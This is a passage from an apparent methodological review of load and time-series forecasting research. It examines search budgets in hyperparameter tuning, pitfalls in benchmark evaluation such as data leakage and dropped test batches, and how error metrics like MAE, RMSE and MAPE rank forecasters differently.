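
These procedures use very different numbers of trainings in ordinary practice:

| Procedure | Trainings |
|---|---|
| Manual search | usually no count |
| Grid, three values of three hyperparameters | 27 |
| Random search or TPE | as many as the team decides |
| Successive halving from 27 settings | 27 started, one finished |
| Genetic algorithm or swarm, 10 settings over 30 rounds | about 300 |

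A particle swarm search that trains 300 models has about eleven times as many chances of a good result as a 27-point grid, and more trials lower the expected best error whatever the search method. The swarm can also try any value in a range, not just those listed in the grid. If the search chooses the inputs or the network's depth as well, the winner may be a different model from the baseline. When a PSO-LSTM beats an LSTM, any of these differences could be the reason.

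*On the Benefits of Using Metaheuristics in the Hyperparameter Tuning* (Bacanin, Stoean and colleagues, 2023) compares grid search with several metaheuristics for tuning an LSTM that forecasts electricity load one step ahead on one open European dataset. Grid search reached an R² (the share of the variation in load that the forecasts explain) of 0.9136, and even the worst metaheuristic reached 0.9515. On the same test data, this difference corresponds to a 44% lower mean squared error.

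This large gain supports the article's criticism that few recent load-forecasting methods tune their hyperparameters at all. It is weaker evidence for metaheuristics, because the abstract does not give the number of trainings behind either figure, and the budgets may not have matched. Every metaheuristic beat the grid by a wide margin, so the most likely cause is something they had in common, such as more trainings or a finer choice of values, and random search over the same ranges could have had both.

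Bouktif, Fiaz and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Sequence LSTM-RNN Deep Learning and Metaheuristics for Electric Load Forecasting*, used a genetic algorithm and a swarm algorithm to tune an LSTM on nine years of half-hourly electricity consumption in France. Each algorithm had a population of 20 and ran for 30 rounds, so it could train up to about 600 networks, on a reduced dataset to save time. The baseline was an LSTM that the same team had tuned by hand in earlier work. The article does not report how many networks they trained for that baseline, and its descriptions of the effort differ. The abstract mentions "limited experience", while the introduction mentions "extensive experimentation".

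The RMSE was 311 megawatts with the genetic algorithm, 343 with the swarm and 353 with manual tuning. The gap between the two metaheuristics is 32 megawatts, compared with 10 between the swarm and manual tuning. The article also gives the three RMSEs as percentages of the average load: 0.621%, 0.622% and 0.643%. On one test set, both measures should show the same relative gaps, but the genetic algorithm's advantage over manual tuning is 12% in megawatts and 3% in the load percentages, so at least one of the article's figures is probably wrong.

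Bouktif and colleagues compared the genetic algorithm's LSTM with the manual one over 15 time windows and got a p-value of 0.047 in a one-tailed test. A two-tailed test would double that to 0.094. Even a clearly significant result would not have isolated the effect of the search procedure, because the search also selected which stretches of the past two months the network received as input. The search budget is hard to reconstruct because the team set the swarm's constants by trial and error and the number of rounds after several experiments, and those runs are not counted in the 600. The search space is also unclear, since the winning networks use an activation function (leaky ReLU) and an optimizer (Adamax) that are missing from the article's lists of options. Bouktif and colleagues note that random search usually finds better models than grid search in less time, but they report no random-search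 run.

The same design is still in use. Gao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing LSTM Hyperparameters with Fish Swarm Optimization for Enhanced Power Load Prediction*, tuned an LSTM with a metaheuristic modelled on how fish look for food. The search tests 30 settings in each of 200 rounds, which requires about 6,000 trainings. The tuned LSTM had an RMSE of 102.6, 45% lower than the 185.8 of an LSTM with default settings.

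The winning settings suggest a simpler explanation:

| Setting | Default LSTM | Tuned LSTM | Allowed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| Epochs | 50 | 150 | 10 to 200 |
| Batch size | 32 | 64 | 32 to 256 |
| Hidden units | 64 | 256 | 32 to 512 |

The tuned network is four times as wide as the default, which gives it about sixteen times as many recurrent weights, and it trained for three times as many epochs. Its learning rate is the default, which is the highest value allowed, so a higher one might have done better. If every allowed value is equally likely, about one random draw in ten has at least 256 units, at least 100 epochs and a learning rate in the upper half of the range. With 22 random trials, the chance of including at least one such network is about 91%. Random search could therefore easily have found a much larger and longer-trained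 network than the default, though this doesn't show that it would have reached 102.6.

Gao and colleagues stated the right hypothesis, that their search would beat "default or randomly chosen" hyperparameters, but their results compare it only with the defaults. They also report an RMSE of 115.5 for a PSO-tuned LSTM, 13% higher than their own model's, but don't give the swarm's size or number of rounds. Another baseline, Attention-LSTM, may have been tested on different data. Dividing a model's mean absolute error by its percentage error gives a rough average load, which is between 8,200 and 9,200 for the other five models but about 14,000 for Attention-LSTM.

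### Equal numbers of trials

A fairer comparison gives every procedure the same budget. Huang, Wu and Tseng (2026), in *TRACE-CASH*, ran seven procedures on 41 forecasting tasks, with 200 trials per task and three seeds. Each procedure had to choose both a model, from nine kinds including DLinear and PatchTST, and its hyperparameters. The table gives each procedure's mean rank by test error, where 1 is best, 7 is worst and 4 is average.

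| Procedure | Trials 1–75 | Trials 76–200 | After 200 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 4.15 | 4.81 | 5.24 |
| NSGA-III (evolutionary) | 4.57 | 4.77 | 4.78 |
| MOTPE (TPE with three goals) | 4.20 | 4.46 | 4.24 |
| TPE | 3.69 | 3.91 | 3.85 |
| SMAC3 (Bayesian) | 4.15 | 3.44 | 3.59 |
| SLLMBO (language model with TPE) | 3.50 | 3.44 | 3.37 |
| TRACE-CASH (reinforcement learning) | 3.75 | 3.16 | 2.93 |

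Random search finished last, so the procedure does make some difference at an equal budget. Evolutionary search was behind random search over the first 75 trials and finished ahead by 0.46 in final rank. If all seven procedures were equally good, the standard error of a difference between two final ranks would be about 0.48, so that gap could easily be chance. TPE's lead over random search was 1.39, which is nearly three standard errors.

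NSGA-III was at a disadvantage, however, because it was also minimizing training time and model size, while the ranking measures only accuracy. MOTPE had the same three goals and finished 0.39 ranks behind ordinary TPE. A similar adjustment for NSGA-III would put evolutionary search at about 4.4, still behind TPE and SMAC3, though this is rough because rank differences do not simply add. Ranks also don't show how large the differences in error are, so the best and worst procedures might be 1% apart or 20%. Huang and colleagues themselves developed the procedure that ranked first.

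*Which Optimizer, At What Budget?* (Ganguly and Menzies, 2026) reports a much larger comparison from software engineering. It covers 20 procedures, including PSO, a genetic algorithm, TPE, SMAC and random search, on 106 tasks such as configuring databases and compilers. Every run was repeated 20 times at budgets from 30 to 200 evaluations. The best procedure changed with the budget on 58% of the tasks. A method that samples near known good settings led at small budgets, and differential evolution, a metaheuristic, led at the largest. Procedures with a single goal beat those with several at the same budget, which supports the allowance for NSGA-III. Ganguly and Menzies warn that results may not carry over between software configuration and machine learning, where the error usually changes more smoothly.

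Both studies suggest that metaheuristics need a fairly large number of evaluations. *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) leaves out differential evolution because it typically needs more than the 100 evaluations available there to become competitive. A forecasting team that can run only 40 trainings would therefore have little reason to choose a swarm algorithm over TPE.

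Levchenko and colleagues found smaller differences on financial data. They used TPE, Hyperband and a search based on reinforcement learning to tune three kinds of network that predicted whether bonds in three countries would rise or fall. Each search tried 300 settings and trained each one with 15 seeds. They retrained the best settings from each search 50 times. TPE and Hyperband did slightly better than reinforcement learning, but all three were within one standard deviation of each other.

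That result is less conclusive than it may appear. On German bonds, the best LSTM had an average AUC (a measure of classification accuracy for which 0.5 is guessing) of 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds. That standard deviation describes single networks. An average over 50 networks has a standard error of only about 0.007, so two procedures can lie within one standard deviation of each other and still differ reliably. However, each search ran only once for each network type and country, so nobody knows how much its winner would change if the search were repeated. Either way, with data this noisy, the seed matters more than the search procedure. Levchenko and colleagues mention identical networks that scored 0.56 with one seed and 0.48 with another.

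### The case for metaheuristics

The 2024 review of load forecasting argues that hyperparameters depend on one another, that their effects are non-linear and that a team may have several goals, such as accuracy and speed. Metaheuristics handle all three. They need no gradient or smooth error surface, and they can search whole numbers and categories as well as continuous values. A team with ten graphics cards can also train ten candidate models at the same time.

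These are good reasons to prefer a metaheuristic to a coarse grid or to manual tuning of one hyperparameter at a time. They are weaker reasons to prefer it to random search, which also needs no gradient, accepts any kind of value and runs in parallel. TPE and SMAC also handle mixed search spaces, including those in which some hyperparameters exist only for certain models. A metaheuristic has an advantage over random search if good settings lie close to other good settings, so that earlier results help to find better ones, and if the budget covers enough rounds to make use of those results. It may also beat a surrogate-based search if the error surface is too irregular for the surrogate to predict. The success of differential evolution in the software tournament fits this account. Comparisons with a default LSTM do not test whether LSTM tuning for load forecasting is such a problem.

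### When a longer search makes the forecast worse

A search with more trials can reach a lower validation error by luck alone. Suppose all settings have a true error of 0.170 and their validation errors scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.005. The lowest validation error will be about 0.160 after 27 independent trials, 0.156 after 300 and 0.151 after 6,000. The chosen network will still have an error of 0.170 on new data.

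So far the longer search has only wasted computing time. It increases the expected test error if some settings fit the validation data by chance but do worse than the others on the test data. Suppose 99 settings in 100 have an error of 0.170 on both validation and test data, while the remaining one has an error of 0.160 on validation data and 0.190 on test data. A search with 27 trials has a 24% chance of finding and choosing such a setting, so its expected test error is 0.175. With 300 trials, the chance rises to 95% and the expected test error to 0.189.

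*Beyond Foundation Models* (2026) reports that larger random searches overfitted the validation data when tuning models of tabular data. The average score peaked at 0.50 to 0.53 with 500 to 750 settings, then fell to 0.49 to 0.51 with 4,000. The drop is small, but the larger search used more than five times as much computing. A search for a forecasting model may overfit after fewer settings, because neighbouring windows overlap and a validation set covering a few months contains few independent weeks.

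Time series add another difficulty because the test period comes later and may behave differently. On US bonds, Levchenko and colleagues' tuned networks reached an AUC of 0.60 on the validation data but averaged no more than 0.50 on the test data, which is no better than guessing. Levchenko and colleagues suspect that the market changed. Overfitting may also have contributed, and the causes cannot be separated from these two figures alone.

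Averaging over several seeds reduces the role of luck but does not remove it. Even after 15 trainings per setting, some of the winning settings in the bond study did worse when the team retrained them 50 times. A longer validation period also helps. Hewamalage and colleagues validated on only one horizon at the end of each series, which is reasonable for a dataset with hundreds or thousands of series. For day-ahead forecasts of a single building, the same rule would mean choosing the hyperparameters from one day of validation data.

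If the test set guides the search, the published result is the lowest test error found, which is partly due to luck. In the example where all settings are equally good, a team with 300 trials would report an error of 0.156 instead of 0.170, an apparent improvement of about 8% that is due entirely to chance. Readers cannot detect this bias from the published figure, and it grows with the length of the search.

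The language-model study by Saadallah and colleagues may have tuned on its test data. It splits the data into 70% for training and 30% for testing and describes no separate validation set. It calls the feedback to the language model "validation performance", but it defines RMSE over the test samples and uses RMSE both as feedback and as the final measure. The comparison with Bayesian optimisation is uneven in any case, because the language model starts from the best setting that the Bayesian search found and, by design, continues until it beats that result by a set margin. The untuned baseline has a learning rate of one billionth, at which a network barely learns.

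### A test of the search procedure

To find out whether a swarm tunes LSTMs better than simpler methods, a team needs a second search that differs only in its procedure. Random search is the natural control, and *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) calls it a critical baseline for any new tuning method. Both searches should tune the same LSTM with the same inputs, search space and number of training runs. The swarm's total should include any preliminary runs used to set its own constants. The team should not look at the test period until both searches have finished.

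The team should then repeat both searches from new random starts. Retraining only the two winners with many seeds would show how much the results vary with training, but not how much they vary with the search. If the final test errors vary between repeats with a standard deviation of 0.004, ten repeats of each search give the difference a standard error of about 0.0018, so the team could detect an advantage of about 0.004 but not one of 0.001. The team can keep a default LSTM in the results to show how much tuning reduces the error. If the claim is about a new network instead of a new search, the team should tune the old and new networks with the same procedure.

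Running two searches ten times each, with 300 trainings per run, takes 6,000 trainings, about as many as a single run of the fish-swarm search.

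## Do two papers that name the same dataset run the same test?

Two papers that name the same dataset often run different tests. The name identifies roughly where the data came from, but teams can differ in which data they use, how they prepare it and how their code scores the forecasts. Some of these choices make the test easier or harder. Others give a model information about the values it has to predict, which can lower its error far more than tuning does.

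### Versions, splits and cleaning

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced 401 datasets through the papers on 22 pretrained forecasters. They found that the same dataset can appear under several names and that different datasets can share a name. The consumption data that most papers call Electricity are also called ECL and were originally named ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014. The usual benchmark version has 26,304 hourly values per client, which is exactly three years of data, although the original name suggests four.

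The Monash archive and GluonTS, a forecasting library, both include a dataset of car ride shares in 2015 and cite the same source for it, but the Monash version contains Lyft rides and the GluonTS version contains Uber rides. The name "Solar" is also ambiguous. In the training data for Chronos, it covers solar plants in every US state, at five-minute and hourly intervals. GIFT-Eval uses only the plants in Alabama, at four intervals from ten minutes to a week.

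A reader can catch many cases where the same name refers to different data if both papers give the number of series, their length and the sampling interval. But the reader has to open the data to tell Uber data from Lyft data.

Identical split proportions can also produce different tests. ETTh1 has 17,420 hourly readings, and papers usually describe its split as 60%, 20% and 20%. Ait Yahia and colleagues explain that the convention applies those shares only to the first 20 months. If each month is counted as 30 days, the test period runs from hour 11,521 to hour 14,400. A team that applied the same percentages to the whole series would test on hours 13,937 to 17,420. The two test periods share only 464 hours, less than a fifth of either, but a paper using either one could accurately report "ETTh1, 6:2:2". Readers can tell which period was used only if the paper gives dates or the number of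 test hours.

Cleaning matters most for squared errors. Suppose a model misses by 0.4 in 99% of test hours and by 3 in the other 1%, when demand spikes. Its MSE is 0.248. A team that removes the spikes as outliers before testing gets 0.160 from the same model, 36% less. Filling in missing readings can also lower the error. If a team fills a gap with a straight line and then scores forecasts of that line, it adds hours that are very easy to forecast. When a paper mentions neither step, a reader can't tell whether the team skipped them or just didn't report them.

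Two teams may also test on the same days but give their models different information about them. Khan, Bakht and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting*, point out that many published solar "forecasts" are estimates, because they use the weather measured at the hour in question. A true day-ahead forecast has to use predicted weather, which contains errors, so the two kinds of score are not comparable. The same applies to load models that use temperature. A paper's list of inputs sometimes shows whether the weather was measured or predicted, but an entry that just reads "temperature" does not.

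### The last batch of test windows

Evaluation code usually scores test windows in batches, and the number of windows rarely divides evenly by the batch size. The code released with Informer, an early transformer for long forecasts, introduced a flaw that discards the incomplete last batch. xPatch's developers knowingly kept this flaw, which is known as "drop last" after the setting that causes it.

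On ETTh1, the test period has 2,880 hours. The code starts a new window every hour and lets the input reach back into the validation months, so only the forecast itself has to fit inside the test period. A horizon of 720 hours therefore gives 2,880 − 720 + 1 = 2,161 windows. Batches of 32 cover 2,144 of them and lose 17, while batches of 512 lose 113. The loss changes irregularly with the horizon:

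| Horizon | Test windows | Lost with batches of 32 | Lost with batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 2,785 | 1 | 225 (8.1%) |
| 192 | 2,689 | 1 | 129 (4.8%) |
| 336 | 2,545 | 17 | 497 (19.5%) |
| 720 | 2,161 | 17 | 113 (5.2%) |

The code processes the windows in time order, so the ones it discards are always the latest. With a horizon of 336 and batches of 512, the final 497 hours of the test period, nearly three weeks, do not count towards the score.

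How much this changes the error depends on how those weeks differ from the rest. If the discarded windows have twice the error of the others, including them raises the average by 0.8% for batches of 32 and a horizon of 720, and by 19.5% in the worst case in the table. If they are easier to forecast than average, the bug makes the model look worse than it is. In the PhaseFormer paper's comparison, the best three models on ETTh1 have errors of 0.403, 0.404 and 0.406, a spread of 0.7%, so losing even 17 windows could change their order. The effect is much smaller on long datasets, where one batch is a tiny share of the test.

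In September 2026, Ait Yahia and colleagues checked the test code in the official repositories they had audited. Ten keep the last batch, including those for DLinear, CycleNet, PhaseFormer and the TSLib library. Five still drop it by default: FreTS, Amplifier, PITS, TimeKAN and xPatch. RLinear's repository does too, but its developers last changed it before anyone reported the bug. S-Mamba's code has the faulty setting but tests one window at a time, so it skips no test windows.

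Readers can rarely detect the bug from a paper, since few papers describe this part of their code. It is visible in a single line of the repository, but the current code may not be the code that produced the published table. SparseTSF's repository now keeps the last batch, but Ait Yahia and colleagues quote SparseTSF figures from before the correction. The SparseTSF paper also prints corrected results in an appendix, and those are the ones to compare with newer models.

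### Preprocessing and the ranking

Most benchmarks rescale each series but don't otherwise transform it. In *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?*, Galindo Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026) tested how much results depend on that choice. They took about 29,000 series from the M4 forecasting competition and prepared each in 16 ways by switching four reversible steps on or off. The steps were stabilising the variance, rescaling the values, subtracting the previous reading from each reading, and subtracting the reading from the same point in the previous season. They ran 11 models on every version, for a total of about 5.1 million experiments.

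The table gives the average MASE of six of the models under three of the 16 treatments. "Differences" means that the model forecasts the change from one reading to the next instead of the level.

| Model | No preprocessing | Rescaling only | Differences and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 2.35 | 2.30 | 2.20 |
| Linear regression | 2.87 | 2.87 | 2.27 |
| PatchTST | 2.77 | 2.66 | 3.04 |
| N-BEATS | 4.65 | 4.86 | 5.80 |
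| Simple neural network | 31.88 | 4.86 | 2.21 |
| Informer | 106.75 | 5.51 | 2.25 |

The ranking of the two models reverses between the columns, although neither network changed. PatchTST's error is less than half of Informer's with rescaling alone, but Informer's error is 26% lower than PatchTST's when differencing is added.

The likely reason is that some models contain their own preprocessing. PatchTST subtracts each input window's mean, divides by its standard deviation and reverses both steps after forecasting. ARIMA, a classical statistical model, does its own differencing. Informer and the simple neural network do neither, so a rising trend soon takes their inputs outside the range of the training data. A benchmark that only rescales the data therefore compares models with built-in preprocessing to models without it. Such preprocessing is arguably part of the architecture and should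 count in its favour, but the result is then evidence for the normalisation step, which any team could add to an older network, and not necessarily for the attention layers that the paper is about.

Galindo Padilha and colleagues also report that choosing the best treatment for each series separately lowers the models' errors by 27% to 87%. That is an upper limit, because they picked each winner from 16 candidates after seeing the results, and a forecaster would have to choose beforehand. They also took all hyperparameters from an earlier benchmark, so tuning might have closed some of the gaps. About 24,000 of the 29,000 series are quarterly, so the averages are a weak guide to hourly load. More preprocessing can also increase errors. Stabilising the variance and taking both kinds of differences raised PatchTST's average error above 240,000, because reversing the stabilisation magnified bad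 forecasts exponentially.

Readers can detect this problem more easily than most of the others. A paper normally mentions rescaling, and its description of the network shows whether normalisation is built in. If the new model normalises its inputs and the baselines do not, the comparison is uneven even when every model received the same files.

### Components that contain the future

Many load-forecasting papers break a series into simpler components, such as a slow trend, a daily cycle and fast fluctuations, before training. They use methods such as wavelet transforms, empirical mode decomposition or variational mode decomposition (VMD). Leakage occurs when a team decomposes the whole series before splitting it into training and test parts, because these methods generally compute each component value from readings before and after it.

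Even the simplest decomposition can leak future readings into a model's input. Suppose the trend at each hour is the average of the readings for the hour before, the hour itself and the hour after. If the load is 40, then 50, then 90, the trend at the middle hour is 60. A model that forecasts from the middle hour has the readings 40 and 50, and if it also receives the trend, it can compute the next reading with a linear formula, 3 × 60 − 50 − 40 = 90. This perfect forecast would be impossible in practice, because nobody can compute the trend at the middle hour until the next reading arrives. DLinear, which also uses a moving average, avoids the problem by averaging only within its input window.

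Real decompositions mix past and future in more complicated ways. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) proves that components from one common wavelet method depend on later months as well as earlier ones. Niyogi (2023), in *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning*, shows the same dependence on later data for Indian monsoon rainfall. Adding one year to a series that ended in 1901 changed a component's values for earlier years. Niyogi cites fifteen studies from various fields that decomposed all their data before splitting it.

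Jiang, Wu and Chen (2024), in *Revisiting the Efficacy of Signal Decomposition in AI-based Time Series Prediction*, measured the effect on six datasets, including wave height, wind speed and solar radiation. They trained an LSTM on the raw series alone, with components computed from the whole series, and with components computed only from data before each forecast. They tested three decomposition methods and repeated each run five times. The leaked components lowered the error sharply in every case, by 91.4% for one method on wave height. With past data only, the gain disappeared, and the LSTM did slightly worse than without components. A transformer and a simple network without memory also benefited from the leak. Most of the false gain came from the fastest fluctuations, which are the part of a component most closely tied to the next reading.

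There is strong evidence that leakage inflates accuracy, but weaker evidence that decomposition without leakage is useless. Jiang and colleagues seem to have decomposed the training period in one pass, so the components used in training contained information about the following hours that was missing in the test. A network that had learned to rely on that information would do badly in the test for that reason alone.

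In *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning*, Gao, Du and colleagues (2021) say that most forecasting studies that use decomposition do it improperly. For each forecast, their own model decomposes only a stretch of past data, and they report that it beat eleven others on twenty Australian load series. It also differed from those models in other ways, so the result doesn't show how much the decomposition helped. *VMDNet* (2025), a model for electricity demand, similarly decomposes each input window separately.

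Readers can sometimes spot this fault because papers often describe their steps in order or show them in a flow chart. An implausibly large gain is another sign. *Variational Mode Decomposition and Linear Embeddings are What You Need* (2024) reports that VMD cut the RMSE of a linear model from 1.380 to 0.010 on ETTm2, a dataset of 15-minute readings from an electricity transformer. The data had been rescaled, so 0.010 is about a hundredth of a standard deviation. The paper describes cleaning, rescaling and then decomposing the dataset, but does not say when it was split. Leakage would explain both the size of the gain and how such a simple model achieved it, but the description does not prove that leakage occurred.

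### Overlapping windows and shuffled validation

Neighbouring windows overlap heavily, so a random split puts near-copies of most test windows into the training set. If a team randomly assigns 80% of windows to training, a test window has a 96% chance of having at least one of its two immediate neighbours in the training set.

Albelali and Ahmed (2025) studied a subtler version of the problem in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*. They trained a small LSTM on 1,462 daily temperature readings and prepared the data in two ways. In the first, which they call leaky, they cut the series into windows before splitting it. In the second, they split the series first and then cut each part into windows separately. They tried both with an 80/20 split in time order, a similar split that included a validation set, and ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the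 test set. They ran each combination about ten times. The table shows how much lower the RMSE was when they cut the windows first.

| Input window and forecast | 80/20 split | Split with validation part | Ten-fold cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days, 1 day ahead | 0.2% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| 7 days, 1 day ahead | 2.3% | 2.7% | 7.2% |
| 3 days, 1 day ahead | 0.2% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| 10 days, 2 days ahead | −2.5% | 1.6% | 19.3% |
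| 10 days, 3 days ahead | 2.6% | 5.0% | 20.5% |

The small figures for the 80/20 split make sense. When the windows stay in time order, every training target comes before the first test target, and a test input that reaches back into the training period contains only data that a real forecaster would have.

The figures around 20% are harder to accept as measurements of leakage. Albelali and Ahmed attribute them in their discussion to shuffled folds, but their methods section describes folds in time order. If the folds were in time order, only about a dozen of some 1,300 training windows contain readings that the model must forecast in the test fold, and only as inputs. That seems too few to cut the error by a fifth. The 19.3% figure also depends on the error without leakage, which varied widely between runs (mean 2.09, standard deviation 0.47). With leakage, the error was lower for forecasts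 two days ahead (1.68) than one day ahead (1.86), which suggests that something other than leakage affected the results.

Their preliminary runs give a better estimate of the effect of shuffling. With 50 passes through the training data, a random 80/20 split gave an RMSE of 1.63 and a sequential one 1.78. The two test sets contain different days, so some of the 8% difference may be because the random split's test days were easier to forecast. Ten-fold cross-validation tests nearly every day whether or not the folds are shuffled, and its error was 1.67 in the runs labelled random and 1.85 in the sequential ones. If "random" means that the folds were shuffled, shuffling lowered the error by about 10%.

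For solar power, Khan and colleagues found shuffled cross-validation only "mildly optimistic", so the size of the effect varies. They also warn that most libraries for automated model search shuffle by default. A reader can detect the fault when a paper mentions a random split or plain k-fold cross-validation. If the paper names only the library or the split proportions, the reader has to check the code. It is nearly impossible to tell from a paper whether a team cut its windows before or after a sequential split, but the fault also matters least in that case.

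### Test data in a pretraining corpus

Even when the test series is split perfectly, a pretrained forecaster may already have been trained on the same data. Meyer and colleagues found that only 6% of their 401 datasets had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the 22 models. Australian Electricity Demand, a Monash dataset, is in the training data of Lag-Llama and Timer, while the developers of Chronos and TimesFM used it to test forecasts of supposedly unseen series. A low error on this dataset therefore doesn't mean the same thing for every model.

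GIFT-Eval compares an existing version of the forecaster Moirai, whose training data included 0.1% of the benchmark's test data, with a new version trained without any overlap. On five-minute traffic readings from Seattle at a medium horizon, the largest model's percentage error was 0.33 with the overlap and 0.85 without. For the smallest model, the figures were 0.75 and 0.77, so larger models may memorise more. On a taxi dataset at the same horizon, however, all three sizes did worse with the overlap. The two versions also learned from different collections of data, so the overlap is not the only difference between them. Meyer and colleagues average these results over several datasets, but six pairs of figures appear twice in their table under different dataset names and horizons, which makes the averages unreliable.

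A model can also learn about a test period from other series that moved with the test series. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz in which a model forecast metro ridership in Madrid without having seen any metro data. The mean absolute error was 248 when the training data included bus, road and train ridership from the test period, and 439 when those series stopped before it.

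Madrid is an extreme case, because nearly all the training series moved together. Meyer and colleagues therefore built a harder test around the stock market crash of early 2020. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and asked it to forecast the S&P 500, which was not in the training set. In one version the training indices ended in December 2019, and in the other they ran through 2020. The 2020 data made up about 1,600 of 205,000 readings. Up to the start of May, the average error over ten seeds was 190 with the 2020 data and 217 without it, a gap of about three standard errors. After that the two versions did equally well.

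Other evidence from finance points the opposite way. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, used forecasters whose developers had trained a new version for each year on data up to that year. This let them give the same past returns to a version trained only on data from before the forecast date and to versions trained on up to three more years. For the US market, the versions trained on later data did worse in 18 of 20 combinations of model and horizon. The typical increase in error was about 6% of the error of a simple historical average. When the training data covered firms worldwide instead of only American ones, training on later data typically reduced the error slightly.

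The two findings are compatible. A crash leaves a similar shape in many indices at once, which a model can reuse, but the patterns in ordinary monthly returns from 2015 may help little in forecasting 2010. Chen and colleagues also compare separately trained models, so part of the difference may come from the training runs rather than the dates.

If a paper lists every dataset in its training corpus, readers can in principle find direct overlap with the test data, but renamed and resampled copies make the check laborious. The Sundial paper reports excluding overlaps with GIFT-Eval but does not list the datasets removed. Even a full list of training datasets does not reveal leakage through correlated series. The dates when the training data end and the test begins show whether the two periods overlap, but not whether the overlap raised or lowered the error.

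## Can errors in different metrics or on different scales be converted into one another?

Errors in different metrics or on different scales usually can't be converted into one another. Two teams may use the same dataset version, the same split and sound test code, and still publish figures that readers can't compare, because one reports absolute error in kilowatts and the other reports squared error on rescaled data. A few conversions are exact, but most require the individual forecasts or facts about the data that papers seldom include.

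### The common measures

Let y<sub>t</sub> be the actual value at time t, ŷ<sub>t</sub> the forecast and *n* the number of values forecast. The most common measures average the misses in different ways:

MAE = (1/*n*) Σ |y<sub>t</sub> − ŷ<sub>t</sub>|

MSE = (1/*n*) Σ (y<sub>t</sub> − ŷ<sub>t</sub>)², and RMSE = √MSE

MAPE = (100%/*n*) Σ |y<sub>t</sub> − ŷ<sub>t</sub>| / |y<sub>t</sub>|

sMAPE = (100%/*n*) Σ |y<sub>t</sub> − ŷ<sub>t</sub>| / ((|y<sub>t</sub>| + |ŷ<sub>t</sub>|)/2)

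The mean absolute error (MAE) and the RMSE are in the units of the data, such as kilowatts, and the MSE is in squared units. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the actual value. Its symmetric version (sMAPE) divides by the average of the actual value and the forecast, which keeps the result between 0% and 200% (*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models*, 2025).

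Two further measures compare the model with a simple reference:

MASE = MAE / *a*, where *a* = (1/(*T* − *m*)) Σ<sub>t=m+1…T</sub> |y<sub>t</sub> − y<sub>t−m</sub>|

R² = 1 − Σ (y<sub>t</sub> − ŷ<sub>t</sub>)² / Σ (y<sub>t</sub> − ȳ)²

In the MASE, *a* is the average error of the seasonal naive forecast on the *T* training values, and *m* is the season length, such as 24 for hourly data with a daily cycle. R² compares the model with a constant forecast equal to the test mean ȳ. It is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts only as good as that constant.

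Some models forecast a whole probability distribution. The usual measure for these is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

Here *F*(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be z or less, and 1{z ≥ y} is 1 if z is at least the actual value y and 0 otherwise. The score is low when the distribution is narrow and close to the actual value. If a forecast puts all its probability on one number, the score equals the absolute error. Benchmarks usually estimate the score from a few quantiles, which are values that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability.

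### The best forecast depends on the measure

Suppose a forecaster knows that a workshop's load in the next hour will be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10 kilowatts, with equal probability, and must forecast a single number. The table shows the expected error of three possible forecasts.

| Forecast | Expected MSE | Expected MAE | Expected MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 2.4 | 53% |
| 3 | 11 | 2.2 | 69% |
| 4 | 10 | 2.4 | 99% |

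The mean of the five values, 4, gives the lowest squared error, and the median, 3, gives the lowest absolute error. The percentage error is lowest at 2, because the same miss counts for more when the actual value is small. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that the best forecast for percentage error is generally the median of a distribution with density proportional to *f*(y)/y, where *f*(y) is the probability density of the outcome. Dividing by y gives low values extra weight.

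Two metrics can rank the same forecasters in opposite orders. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a very volatile asset price. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the data and always forecast the true mean, while a "pessimist" forecast 0.05 every day. The statistician had the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, and a percentage error about one eighteenth of the statistician's. A forecaster who aimed only for a low percentage error would have forecast almost zero every day.

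A neural network's training loss raises the same issue, because a network trained on squared error learns to forecast the mean, while one trained on absolute error learns to forecast the median. In the workshop example, switching from the mean to the median lowers the MAE by 8% and raises the MSE by 10%, although the forecast uses no new information about the load. If one paper's network was trained on absolute error and another's on squared error, that choice may account for part of the difference between their MAEs.

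The practical effect of this is less clear. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) cites Kolassa's argument that a team should train on the measure it will report. It also cites experiments by Koutsandreas and colleagues in which optimising for one measure and evaluating on another had an insignificant effect on accuracy. Both can be right, because the mean and the median are the same for a symmetric distribution and differ most for skewed ones, such as the load of a single house.

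### One test, three winners

The measures can rank forecasters differently even on the same set of forecasts. Suppose the actual loads in four hours are 4, 100, 100 and 100, and three forecasters miss them by the following amounts.

| Forecaster | Absolute errors | MAE | RMSE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 0, 0, 0 | **3** | 6 | 75% |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | **4** | 28% |
| C | 0, 0, 10, 10 | 5 | 7.1 | **5%** |

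A has the lowest MAE because its total absolute error is the smallest. B has the lowest RMSE because it makes no large errors. C has the highest MAE and RMSE of the three, but it has the lowest MAPE because its errors occur only when the load is high.

The low reading dominates the MAPE column. A's miss of 12 on an actual value of 4 is an error of 300%. If the low reading were 0.4 and the misses stayed the same, B's MAPE would rise from 28% to 253%. If the reading were 0, the MAPE would be undefined, which is a common problem with solar power, which is zero every night, and with appliances that switch off.

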